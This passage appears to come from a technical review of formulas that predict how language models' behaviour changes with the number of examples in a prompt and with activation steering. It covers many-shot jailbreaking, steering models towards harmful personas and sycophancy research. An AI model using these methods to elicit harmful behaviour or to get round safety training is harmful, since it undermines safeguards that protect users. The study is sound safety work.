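This is encouraging, but the test was not a hard one. The five tasks were equally common and of the same kind, so a formula whose "priors" measured something else might also have given five similar values. A mixture with unequal shares, say 50%, 30%, 10%, 5% and 5%, would show whether the fit can recover them. Arora and colleagues came closer to such a test in their fine-tuning experiments, where they trained the networks further on just one of the five tasks.

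### Does the order of the examples matter?

Like the power law, the Bayesian law has no term for the order of the examples. Statisticians call data exchangeable if their order makes no difference. For examples drawn independently from one source, exchangeable predictions and Bayesian inference are equivalent, so reordering the examples is a natural way to test the Bayesian hypothesis.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability, the martingale property. Suppose a prompt contains 50 coin flips and the model gives heads a probability of 60% for the next one. Now let the model write ten more flips itself and read off the probability again. It will differ from run to run, but the average over many runs must still be 60%, because the model has learned nothing new about the coin by generating flips. In symbols,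 for every outcome z and every k ≥ 1,

P(flip n+1 = z | first n flips) = P(flip n+k = z | first n flips)

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4, and compared each with a Bayesian reference. After seeing 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the expected range when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Violations were more frequent when the models generated 100 more. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, all models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

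Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The failures on long continuations are weak evidence against the hypothesis, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. Falck and colleagues raise this problem, so they focus on short continuations. The failures on the bell-curve and patient data are stronger evidence, because the models generated only half as many examples in those tests as they had read.

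As the number of observed flips grew, the models' uncertainty shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but at close to that rate in Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 model.

The drift may depend on the task. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient to establish it.

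The more important question for learning curves is how far a model's predictions are from the Bayesian ones when the experimenter supplies the examples. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference, but measure how much these effects reduce predictive accuracy in two Qwen2.5 models. After 256 symbols from a random source, the models' predictions were worse than the Bayesian ones by 0.011 to 0.020 bits per symbol with two possible symbols, and by 0.022 to 0.039 with four.

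These numbers are small, but with 256 symbols a simple frequency count gives nearly the same predictions as Bayes' rule. The two differ mainly in short prompts. In the two-symbol task, with four symbols in the prompt and predictions averaged over different orders, the models were closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the frequency count by 0.13 to 0.15 bits. Much of this advantage arises because a pure frequency count gives zero probability to a symbol that has not yet appeared. The experiment therefore rules out pure frequency counting, but not the many other methods that, like Bayes' rule, give some probability to unseen symbols.

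### Coin flips that change and curves through points

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) examines how language models update their predictions about a biased coin. Without examples, every model tested gave heads a higher probability than tails. Describing the coin's bias in words had little effect on the base models, which still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. Example flips changed the predictions much more.

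The researchers then used a sequence of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating reproduced the models' predictions poorly, but a modified version, in which each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a factor γ, reproduced them well. The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across eight models. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.88, so a flip ten places back had 28% of the weight of the latest one. For the version trained to follow instructions it was 0.47, which reduced that flip's weight to 0.05% of the latest one's.

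Gupta and colleagues attribute most deviations from Bayesian behaviour to poor priors rather than faulty updates. That is hard to reconcile with a γ of 0.47, which means the model practically ignores all but the last few flips. But the coin did change in this experiment, and a Bayesian learner that expects such changes should also discount old flips. Whether forgetting is a fault therefore depends on what the learner assumes about the coin.

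In-context learning can't always involve forgetting at these rates. Even with γ = 0.91, 50 identical examples supply 99% of the evidence that an unlimited number would. Yet Claude 2.0's compliance with harmful requests was still rising beyond 128 shots.

*BayesBench* (2026) used coins with fixed biases and showed models 100 flips, one per turn. The predictions mostly moved in the right direction. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones were often overconfident, moving towards 0% or 100% when the Bayesian reference was still far from either. Larger models therefore separated the different coins more clearly, but their probabilities were still not Bayesian.

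Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) studied a more complex case than coins in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 points from an unknown function and had them predict its value at a new input. The functions came from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, so Gaussian-process regression with the right settings is the Bayesian solution. The models' errors generally approached those of the regression as they saw more points. Their errors stayed well below the error expected from copying the value of the nearest known point.

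For some quickly varying functions, the models' errors were lower than the regression's. No method can beat the exact optimum on average, so either chance played a part or the regression was not quite optimal. An error close to the optimum, like the shape of a learning curve, does not show which method a model uses.

Akata and colleagues also tried to infer the language models' priors by finding which assumptions about smoothness made the models' predictions most likely. For functions of one variable, the best fit came from assuming rough, unpredictable functions. But the method favours rough functions because they allow a wider range of predictions. It favoured them even when the researchers ran it on predictions from a regression that assumed smooth functions, so a prior inferred from behaviour this way can reflect the method's bias. After a correction, the language models' predictions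 fitted smoother functions better in some cases.

The best evidence for the Bayesian reading comes from Feder and Urbanke, who used it to predict behaviour outside the training conditions. In one test, they trained transformers on sequences in which each token combined two independent chains of symbols, then scrambled the token labels so that the chains were no longer independent. In one setting, the Bayesian calculation predicted a lasting extra loss of 2.237 bits per token, and the transformer's extra loss was 2.309 after 1,024 tokens. In another test, the rules of both chains changed midway. The predicted extra loss was 0.345 bits, twice that for one chain, and the measured extra loss was 0.350.

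The researchers could calculate these predictions from the training data alone, which isn't possible with a curve fit. But the networks were small, and the researchers knew the exact source of every sequence. In that setting, the Bayesian predictor is also the one that minimises the training loss, so a well-trained network should end up close to it. For a large model trained on web text, nobody can write down the source or calculate the ideal prediction.

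Arora and colleagues consider their results compatible with a Bayesian interpretation, but they do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners, because non-Bayesian formulas fit equally well. They add that exact Bayesian reasoning over web-scale text may be beyond current models, which might still behave in an approximately Bayesian way. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues for using Bayesian models on systems that only roughly approximate Bayesian inference, partly because their deviations from it are informative. A fitted prior of 0.001 is useful if it helps to predict the crossover, even if the network stores no such probability.

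## Can one formula cover both examples in the prompt and changes to activations?

The Bayesian law of Arora and colleagues counts every shot equally and has no term for changes made inside the network. Bigelow and colleagues addressed both points with a formula for the log odds of a behaviour, the log of the ratio between its probability and that of its alternative:

log odds = a m + b + γ n^(1-d)

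Here b is the log odds with no shots and no steering, γ is the evidence in the first shot, and d is the evidence discount, which makes later shots count for less. The strength of activation steering is m, and a converts it into log odds.

Log odds translate into a probability through

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

Probability is an S-shaped function, or sigmoid, of the log odds. Log odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, −4 means 1.8% and +4 means 98.2%. Adding 2 to the log odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises a probability of 98.2% only to 99.8%.

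### Why later shots count for less

The formula assumes that the model assigns probability to only two concepts, a target such as a psychopathic persona and everything else. The log odds of the target are then the prior log odds, b, plus the evidence, which is the difference between the two concepts' log-likelihoods.

Bigelow and colleagues took their measure of evidence from a 2008 model of human rule learning by Goodman and colleagues. Each label that does not fit a concept lowers that concept's log-likelihood by the same amount. Every label in Bigelow and colleagues' prompts fits the target concept, so only the alternative's log-likelihood falls, by the same amount with each shot. The evidence is therefore proportional to the number of shots, n, as in the plain Bayesian law.

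Measured curves rise more slowly than that, which is why the formula needs a discount. Bigelow and colleagues assumed, from the power-law results, that the NLL of the nth example exceeds its floor by A n^(-d). The sum over all n examples is roughly

A (1^(-d) + 2^(-d) + … + n^(-d)) ≈ (A / (1 − d)) n^(1-d)

They defined γ as A / (1 − d), so the total evidence from n shots is γn^(1 − d). With d = 0, every shot counts equally. With d = 0.5, the evidence grows as the square root of n, so doubling it takes four times as many shots. If γ is also 1, the first shot adds 1 to the log odds, the second 0.41, the 16th 0.13 and the 100th 0.05. The total evidence can grow without limit as long as d is below 1, whereas the forgetting that Gupta and colleagues fitted to coin flips limits it.

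The discount does not follow from Bayes' rule. It makes the formula fit the data better but does not explain why later shots count for less. The resulting curve is not a power law, although the derivation starts from one. With b = −4, γ = 1, d = 0.5 and no steering, the NLL falls by a factor of 27 between 64 and 128 shots, and by a factor of 108 between 128 and 256. Under a power law without a floor, the two factors would be equal. The difference is easy to miss on a plot of probabilities, because all three values lie between 98% and 100%.

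### Steering as a change of prior

To build a steering vector, Bigelow and colleagues gave the model questions paired with the answer that matches the persona, and the same questions paired with the opposite answer. They recorded the activations at the last token in one layer, averaged them for each set and subtracted one average from the other. Adding m times this vector to that layer's activations pushes the model towards the persona if m is positive and away from it if m is negative.

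The argument that this changes the prior depends on the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network's activations are a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept and nearly perpendicular to one another, and that the log odds of a concept are a linear function of the activations. If v is the vector of activations and u the direction of the concept, then for some weights w and a constant k

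log odds = w·v + k

Adding m u to the activations gives

w·(v + m u) + k = (w·v + k) + m (w·u)

The added term does not contain v, so steering shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. If we write a for w·u, the added term becomes the a m in the formula. Real steering vectors only approximate the true direction of a concept, so Bigelow and colleagues fitted a to the behaviour instead of calculating it from the vector.

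In Bayes' rule, the part of the log odds that does not depend on the examples is the prior, which is why they interpret steering as a change of prior. A fixed amount of extra evidence would also shift the log odds by a constant, and only the discount on later shots makes it distinguishable from a change of prior. With b = −4, γ = 1 and d = 0.5, four shots raise the log odds to −2, and so does a steering term of +2 with no shots. Either way, the behaviour has a probability of 12%. Four more shots raise it to only 24% in the unsteered model, because the fifth to eighth shots carry less evidence than the first four. In the steered model, four more shots raise it to 50%, because they are the first four.

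### The crossover point

At the crossover point n*, where the target behaviour and its alternative are equally likely, the log odds are zero, so

γ n*^(1-d) = −(a m + b)

n* = (−(a m + b) / γ)^(1/(1-d))

This applies only if a m + b is negative. If it is positive, the behaviour is the likelier one even without examples.

With the same invented values as before, the crossover without steering is at 4² = 16 shots. A steering term of +2 lowers it to 2² = 4 shots, and a term of −2 raises it to 6² = 36. The table gives the probability of the behaviour in each case.

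| Shots | Steering term −2 | No steering | Steering term +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98.2% |
| 64 | 88% | 98.2% | 99.8% |

Equal steps of steering move the crossover by different numbers of shots. A term of +2 lowers it by 12 shots, while −2 raises it by 20 and −4 raises it by 48. Under the plain Bayesian law, where d is zero, equal steps would move it by equal amounts. So the discount makes steering against a behaviour more effective than it would be under the plain law, at least when measured in shots. It also makes the crossover sensitive to errors in d. If d were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the unsteered crossover would be at 32 shots instead of 16, and the crossover with a term of −2 would be at 88 instead of 36.

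### What the experiments tested

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. In each set, the answer that matched the persona was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half.

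Bigelow and colleagues measured the probability of the matching answer at 25 prompt lengths from 0 to 128 shots, averaging over 100 random prompts each time. They did this at many steering strengths and used 29 of them for the fits. For each combination of model and data set, they fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and d to the resulting 725 averages.

To test the formula, they divided the 29 strengths into ten groups of two or three neighbouring values and predicted the results for each group from a fit to the other nine. A March 2026 revision added a larger Llama model, the relabelled sentiment task, and some traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science or music. The table gives the correlations between predictions and measurements.

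| Model or task | All held-out probabilities | Crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not reported |
| Traits with a high prior | 0.87 | not reported |
| Relabelled sentiment | 0.96 | not reported |

This is a good result for a formula with four adjustable numbers, and it holds across models from three developers. But the test concerns steering strengths, not prompt lengths. Every fit included prompts of up to 128 shots, so we can't tell from the correlations whether measurements of only the first 16 shots would have been enough to predict the rest.

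Correlation also misses some kinds of error. Predictions that were all ten percentage points too high would still correlate perfectly with the measurements, as would crossover points that were all double the measured values. The models adopted these personas after relatively few shots, so many of the averages lie on a long plateau near 100%. A formula can have a high correlation because it separates the plateau from the low values, even if it places the rise between them less accurately. Bigelow and colleagues gave crowded ranges of n less weight in the fit, but that does not reduce their weight in the correlation.

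The choice of data sets also helped. Bigelow and colleagues selected behaviours they expected to start at a low probability and get close to 100% within 128 shots. The formula always ends at 100% because it equates the probability of the behaviour with the probability of the concept, and it has no counterpart to P+, the ceiling in the Bayesian law. A behaviour that levels off at 60% would therefore be a harder test for the belief-updating model than any of the five personas.

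### Strong steering

As the steering strength m increased, the probability of the persona followed the S-shaped curve that the formula predicts, but only within a limited range of m. For Llama-3.1-8B, this range was about −3 to 3 for the three harmful personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Above and below the range, the probability moved towards 50%, even with long prompts, whereas the formula predicts that it continues towards 0% or 100%.

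Independent work supports both parts of this pattern. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived an S-shaped response from a simplified network, then steered eleven real models towards concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. A second language model judged whether the output contained each concept. Most of the curves were S-shaped, with some exceptions where strong steering made the models produce mainly punctuation. The experiment did not vary the number of examples in the prompt, so it supports the steering term but not its combination with the evidence term.

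Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that when steering becomes extremely strong, the output no longer depends on the prompt. Transformers rescale their activations before computing the output, so a large enough steering vector leaves almost no contribution from anything else. This probably explains the 50% as well. If a model gives "Yes" the same probability for every statement, say 80%, it matches the persona with probability 80% on the half of the statements where the persona's answer is "Yes" and 20% on the other half, which averages 50%.

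Moderate steering can also fail. Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect on Microsoft's phi-4-mini-instruct. They suggest that this model may represent beliefs non-linearly, that their method may build poor vectors for it, or that it may have no distinct representation of the concepts. In the other models, steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and the main experiments used the layer with the strongest effect in a preliminary test.

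### Averages and two-way concepts

The formula describes averages over 100 prompts, and steering may affect individual prompts differently. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect varies widely within and between data sets. Even on the six data sets where steering worked best, it made the intended answer less likely for 9.5% to 22.5% of samples. The fitted value of *a* can be positive even when steering has a negative effect on a sizeable minority of prompts, so a crossover point calculated from it does not apply to every prompt.

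The restriction to two concepts is more fundamental. The sentiment task has three labels, but the formula still distinguishes only the ordinary labelling from the rotated one. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate short stories for six emotions after every sentence. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, and the side effects were larger for emotions that lay closer together in a map of the model's ratings. A formula covering all six emotions would need to describe how steering towards each one affects the others. It would also need a different measure of evidence, because one sentence of a story can carry far more information than the next, while the shots in the persona prompts are much alike.

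The linear representation hypothesis also has problems. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the model learned to imitate them. As the mean of the numbers changed, the activations followed a curved path. When the researchers steered in a straight line from the activations for a mean of 300 towards those for 700, the predictions at a mean of 500 were spread much too widely. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to correct. The straight line in the belief-updating model may therefore be a good approximation only over short distances, which fits the model's failure at high steering strengths.

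### Does steering leave the evidence alone?

Changing the prior should shift the log odds by the same amount no matter how many examples follow. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest outside test of this in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They showed models a record of coin flips, steered them with the difference in activations between records with 75% and 25% heads, and then added new flips.

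When the vector stayed in place at every position, the result depended on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B it shifted the log odds by a constant amount, as the formula requires. In Qwen3.8-27B the shift grew with the number of new flips, so the steering term and the evidence term were not independent. In Qwen3-8B the vector had no effect on the prediction until new flips arrived, and then made the model much less responsive to them. Raising the share of heads among 16 new flips from 25% to 75% increased the predicted probability of heads by about 34 percentage points without steering, but by only 5 with it.

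Li and colleagues also added the vector only once, at the end of the record, so that it did not act on the new flips directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, 16 new flips removed at least 88% of its effect, while a real record of flips kept 42% of its influence. Qwen3-8B gave a similar result. A neutral passage of the same length left the effect in place in both models, so the loss came from the new evidence. In Qwen3.8-27B, the effect lasted at least as well as that of a real record. Bigelow and colleagues steered throughout the prompt, so these results do not contradict their data. But the formula does not cover a single intervention early in a conversation, and treating such an intervention as a lasting change of prior would be wrong for the two smaller models.

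The evidence term is similarly limited because it depends on n but not on how the examples are arranged. In the coin experiments, Llama-3.1-8B responded to 16 new flips on a separate line after a record of 64 flips, but barely responded when the same flips continued the record's line. If persona prompts behave the same way, γ and d describe the combination of a model and a particular prompt format.

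## Which formula fits best, and does it forecast?

Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula at steering strengths they had left out of the fit, but every fit included the longest prompts. Much of the other evidence for these formulas is also close fits to complete curves. A close fit is weak support for any one formula, because several falling or S-shaped curves can match the same points if each has three or four adjustable numbers.

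Arora and colleagues came across a good example while choosing rivals for their Bayesian law. The bounded power law levels off at both ends. So does the logistic function, the standard S-shaped curve of statistics, when it takes the logarithm of n as its input. Written the same way, the two are

bounded: NLL(n) = C / (1 + n/n_c)^α + F

logistic: NLL(n) = C / (1 + (n/n_c)^α) + F

The bounded and logistic laws differ only in whether the exponent applies to the whole bracket or just to n/n_c, and they are identical when α is 1. With C = 8 and no floor, a bounded law with α = 0.5 and n_c = 4 stays within about 0.2 of a logistic law with α = 0.73 and n_c = 13.4 from 0 to 64 shots. With ordinary scatter in the measurements, nobody could choose between them. But at 1,024 shots, the answer's probability is 61% under the bounded law and 72% under the logistic law. The logistic exponent is also almost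 50% larger, so a fitted exponent means little without its formula.

### Four laws on artificial data

Arora and colleagues compared the power, bounded, logistic and Bayesian laws on networks they had trained on artificial data from five tasks. They measured error in the probabilities, not the NLLs, using the normalised root mean squared error (NRMSE), which is the root mean squared error divided by the average measured value. If the average probability is 50%, an NRMSE of 0.03 means a typical error of 1.5 percentage points.

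To test forecasts, they fitted each law to the first part of every curve and measured the error on the rest. The table shows average errors across the five depths at which networks learned in context. The last row is for fits to the whole curve, so it measures interpolation.

| Part of the curve fitted | Bayesian | Power | Logistic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 0.0493 | 0.0621 | 0.0814 | 0.1138 |
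| First 10% | 0.0439 | 0.0415 | 0.0611 | 0.0572 |
| First 20% | 0.0347 | 0.0342 | 0.0354 | 0.0356 |
| First 50% | 0.0295 | 0.0288 | 0.0286 | 0.0287 |
| All of it | 0.0279 | 0.0274 | 0.0268 | 0.0272 |

The four laws fit whole curves almost equally well. The logistic law fits best and the Bayesian law worst, but the gap between them is only 0.0011. Training the networks further on one favoured task made all four laws fit worse. Their errors rose to between 0.068 and 0.070 with one training method and to between 0.083 and 0.085 with another.

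The laws do differ in how well they forecast from the first 5% of the points. The Bayesian law had the smallest error at all five depths. Its error was also 0.0472 to 0.0734 lower than the power law's in a second set of networks, which Arora and colleagues had trained for equal numbers of steps instead of with equal compute. But with 10% of the points the power law was slightly ahead, and with 50% the Bayesian law was last again, though by very little.

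The 5% test still matters most to a developer who wants to predict 100 shots from five. If the prompts filled the networks' 1,024-token window, 5% of the points was about 5 to 13 examples, depending on their length. The bounded and logistic laws have four adjustable numbers for each curve, so their poor results with so few points are unsurprising. The Bayesian law has about as many adjustable numbers as the power law (16 and 15 for the five tasks), but it uses the same priors and efficiency κ for every task, so data from each task helps fit the curves for the others. Its advantage may come from this sharing as much as from Bayes' rule. A power law with one exponent for all five tasks would be a useful comparison.

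The original Bayesian law, which has 31 adjustable numbers, shows most clearly that a close fit doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Its error was 0.0269 when fitted to whole curves, about the same as the logistic law's. When it was fitted to only the first 5% of each curve, its error was 0.1820, the worst of all the laws and nearly four times that of the reduced version.

Some of the differences in the table may also reflect the fitting procedure. Arora and colleagues first used an optimiser that gave noisy results and clearly poor scores for some laws, especially the logistic law, and then switched to a better one. Even with the better optimiser, a few bad fits can dominate an average. In the 10% test, the logistic law had an error of 0.1247 on the four-layer networks and no more than 0.058 at any other depth. Arora and colleagues compared only formulas of similar complexity, so the results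 do not show whether any of them beats the simplest forecast, that the probability stays where it was at the last fitted point.

### Seven real models

Arora and colleagues then fitted the laws to seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion weights. They used six data sets: a true-or-false test of common sense, a multiple-choice test of logic, three sets of persona questions, and a set of harmful requests they compiled for the experiment. For each model and data set, they took measurements on 50 long prompts.

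The average errors were 0.1599 for the logistic law, 0.1628 for the Bayesian, 0.1637 for the bounded and 0.1675 for the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the logistic law's error was significantly lower than the Bayesian law's.

These averages depend heavily on the harmful requests, which make up one sixth of the fits but nearly two thirds of the total error. Without them, the averages fall to about 0.071 for the Bayesian law, 0.070 for the power law and just under 0.068 for the other two, so the Bayesian law drops from second place to last. No law fit the harmful requests well, and the lowest error was 0.19, for Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma 2B the errors were between 1.2 and 1.23, so the typical error was larger than the average probability being described. The formulas describe jailbreaking, the behaviour of most concern here, much less accurately than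 they describe yes-or-no answers.

Arora and colleagues' results on real models don't support the strong claim in their abstract that the Bayesian laws accurately predict, in all cases, the conditions under which suppressed behaviours will return. They fitted every curve in that comparison to the whole range of shots they analysed, so the results show only that the laws describe the measurements used to fit them. They report extrapolation results only for the small networks trained on artificial data. They also left out the last 10% of each model's context window, because many models got worse near the end of it. This is reasonable for studying the main trend, but a forecaster relying on the resulting fits would have no warning of the decline.

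In the body of the paper, Arora and colleagues more carefully say that the Bayesian approach "seems to perform better" at extrapolating from a few shots, which is a fair summary of the 5% test. But in an appendix they argue that laws that level off at both ends fit real models better than the power law does, and that Anil and colleagues' toy model of attention therefore can't capture the real mechanism. The differences in fit are too small to support this conclusion. Even a clear difference would be evidence only against that toy model, since other mechanisms might produce a power law over part of the range and level off outside it.

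### Predicting networks in new training conditions

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) provide a stronger kind of evidence in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They predicted the outputs of small transformers, without access to the weights, under training conditions they had not used for the fit.

In one of the three settings, each training sequence consists of coloured balls drawn from one of D urns, each with its own fixed mixture of colours. A network can either memorise the D urns and infer which one the balls come from, or treat any mixture as possible and estimate the proportions of colours from the balls seen so far. Both strategies are Bayesian, but they use different priors. The same two strategies are available in the other two settings, which are linear regression and the classification of noisy items.

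Wurgaft and colleagues observed that the networks moved between the two strategies as training went on and as D changed. They modelled a network's output as a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions. The weight of memorisation follows from its log odds,

log odds = γ s^(1-d) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here s is the number of training steps and ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the average loss on the training data. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and general strategies, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each requires. The first term is evidence, which grows with training steps and is discounted in the same way as evidence from shots in the belief-updating model. The second term is a prior that favours simpler strategies. The researchers fitted only γ, d and β and calculated the other quantities.

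They fitted these three numbers to the networks' predictions at some combinations of s and D. Across 72 settings of network width, sequence length and task dimension, the model explained 97% of the variance in the outputs for regression, agreed with 92% of the outputs for classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. The fitted weights also correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with a direct measure of which strategy the network was closer to, although the researchers had not fitted them to that measure.

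The accuracy figures combine the conditions used for the fit with the new ones, so they don't show how much worse the model did on the new ones alone. But the model uses only three fitted numbers to cover many conditions. An earlier method that fits a separate weight for each condition would need more than 900 numbers for many of these sets, and it can't predict results for unmeasured conditions.

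The formula also has consequences that one can check separately. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of training steps at which a network goes over from the general strategy to memorisation:

s* = (ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1-d))

With d = 0.5, doubling the complexity term quadruples the time to the switch. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore expected this time to grow faster than linearly with the number of urns. It did, although the last two measured points departed from the predicted curve.

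This is good evidence that a formula fitted from outside can forecast a network's behaviour, but the researchers tested the forecasts on held-out training conditions, not on longer prompts. The networks were small, two strategies explained most of what they did, and the test sequences came from the same source as the training data. Nobody could write down a commercial model's competing strategies in this way, let alone measure their complexity.

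### Longer prompts in real models

There is at least one direct test on longer prompts. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, whose forecasts beyond 10,000 tokens had errors of 0.006 to 0.067, models performance P on a scale from 0 to 1 as

P = [1 − exp(−A (X/X_c)^a)] × [1 − exp(−B (L/L_c)^b)] × penalty

where X is the compute used in training and L is the length of the prompt in tokens. Each bracket rises from 0 towards 1. The researchers multiplied the brackets because extra examples are of little use to a model that can't exploit them, and the penalty lowers the forecast sharply once the prompt exceeds the model's context limit. They fitted the formula to 12 versions of Llama 2, with up to 511 worked examples in the prompt.

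For prompts of all lengths, the fitted formula was off by an average of 0.010 for arithmetic, 0.037 for common-sense reasoning and 0.007 for translation. The forecasts for the longer prompts were less than twice as far off, and for translation they were no worse. This is partly because these curves level off early. The first few examples brought most of the improvement, so the data used to fit the formula already included most of the rise before the 10,000-token mark. A behaviour that first appears at 200 shots would be much harder to forecast. The researchers warn that their assumptions may not hold for many-shot jailbreaking.

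The formula was less reliable for other models. On five models left out of the fit, most errors were around 0.05 or less, but Gemma-2-2B did 0.260 better than predicted on common-sense reasoning. The 12 versions of Llama 2 came from only two model sizes, so they covered little more than two levels of training compute, which is not much to determine an exponent from.

Some of the formula's fitted constants have no meaning on their own. A and X_c appear only in the combination A/X_c^a, so doubling one can be cancelled exactly by adjusting the other, and the same is true of B and L_c. The formula has six constants, but data can determine only four independent values. This doesn't affect its forecasts.

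### Agents that work for twelve hours

The most precise forecasts so far concern agents, language models that carry out a task by running programs, editing files and reacting to the results. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeBench*, a study by ByteDance, gave five agents 134 long tasks in areas such as software, science, mathematics and games. Each agent had at least 12 hours per task and made three attempts. The researchers recorded the best score reached so far, on a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged it over all the tasks. They fitted the averages with

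S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where t is time, S_max is the ceiling and t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of it. Zhu and colleagues call this a log-sigmoid. It is the logistic law of Arora and colleagues turned upside down, with hours in place of shots.

Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the scores from 6.5 to 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point for every agent. The forecast was least accurate for GPT-5.4, possibly because its service was interrupted more often in the second half of the runs.

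An error below one point is good, but the scores did not change much between hours 6 and 12. The averages rose by only 2.0 points for the slowest agent and 4.5 for the fastest, so a forecast of no change would have missed the final scores by those amounts. A straight line against the logarithm of time, drawn through the published averages at 2 and 6 hours, misses the 12-hour averages by 0.1 to 2.5 points. The log-sigmoid appears to do better than both, though not by as much as the reported R² of 0.997 might suggest.

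Zhu and colleagues also compared the log-sigmoid with three other S-shaped curves. When fitted to complete runs of 12, 28 and 72 hours, the four curves had errors of 0.390, 0.398, 0.402 and 0.404 points, compared with 0.717 for a straight line in the logarithm of time. The data therefore favour an S-shape but hardly distinguish between the four curves, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. They prefer the log-sigmoid because they can derive it from a model in which solved parts of a task help to solve the remaining parts. In that model, progress is fastest when about half the task is done.

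The choice of formula matters more for forecasts than for fits. All four curves can pass exactly through Claude Opus 4.8's averages of 39.0, 48.1 and 51.3 at 2, 6 and 12 hours, but they then level off at different heights, from about 53 to about 56. The predicted remaining gain therefore ranges from about 2 points to about 5. The study did not compare how well the four formulas forecast.

More importantly, an agent with tools and files does more than learn from its prompt. It can store notes and programs outside the prompt, test its work and submit it to an automatic judge for feedback. It can also get lucky, since its best score never falls and each new attempt is another chance to raise it. To separate luck from learning, Zhu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six independent two-hour attempts. The continuous run scored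 43.0 and the best of the separate attempts scored 36.1, so experience did help. But the continuous run kept both its files and its conversation, and the comparison doesn't show which of them made the difference.

Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the prompt. On 42 tasks, the same agent, with the same access to files, scored higher with room for a million tokens in its prompt than with room for 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. So how much the model can keep in its prompt clearly matters. But the overall curve mixes in-context learning with several other processes, and its regular shape is not evidence that any of the laws for shots will forecast equally well.

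### What a fair test needs

None of these studies uses current models to fit a law for in-context learning on short prompts, where the behaviour is still rare, and then test it on much longer ones. Such a test would take little compute compared with training a model, but how much it proves would depend on the details.

The researchers would have to choose the formula, the fitting procedure and the range of shots before seeing the long prompts. Otherwise they could try several versions and report the one that happened to work, or drop an inconvenient part of the curve. Preregistration, or publishing such choices in advance, is still uncommon in this field, but neighbouring work offers recent examples. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, set their criteria for whether a power law describes the effect of more training data before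 they examined the results. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, preregistered two studies of how the effort needed to make models safe grows with their size. In one, the computing power needed to bring the success rate of attacks on small classifiers below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. In the other, the exponent for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was 0.89. An exponent below 1 could have been reported as evidence that larger models are relatively easier to correct, but under the rule fixed in advance this result counted as undetermined.

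The held-out prompts should be many times longer than the fitted ones, for example 128 and 256 shots when the curve is fitted to the first 16. They should also extend past the point where the behaviour becomes common, because a flat stretch is easy to forecast. Each law should be compared with alternatives fitted by the same procedure to the same points, including a forecast of no change and a straight line in log n. If one law shares constants between tasks, the fits of the alternatives should too.

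The right error measure depends on the question. An NRMSE calculated from probabilities barely increases when the forecast is 0.01% and the true value is 0.1%, but for a company with millions of users, this tenfold difference may matter more than an error of five percentage points near the top of the curve. It is better to compare log probabilities for rare behaviours and the number of shots at the crossover for common ones.

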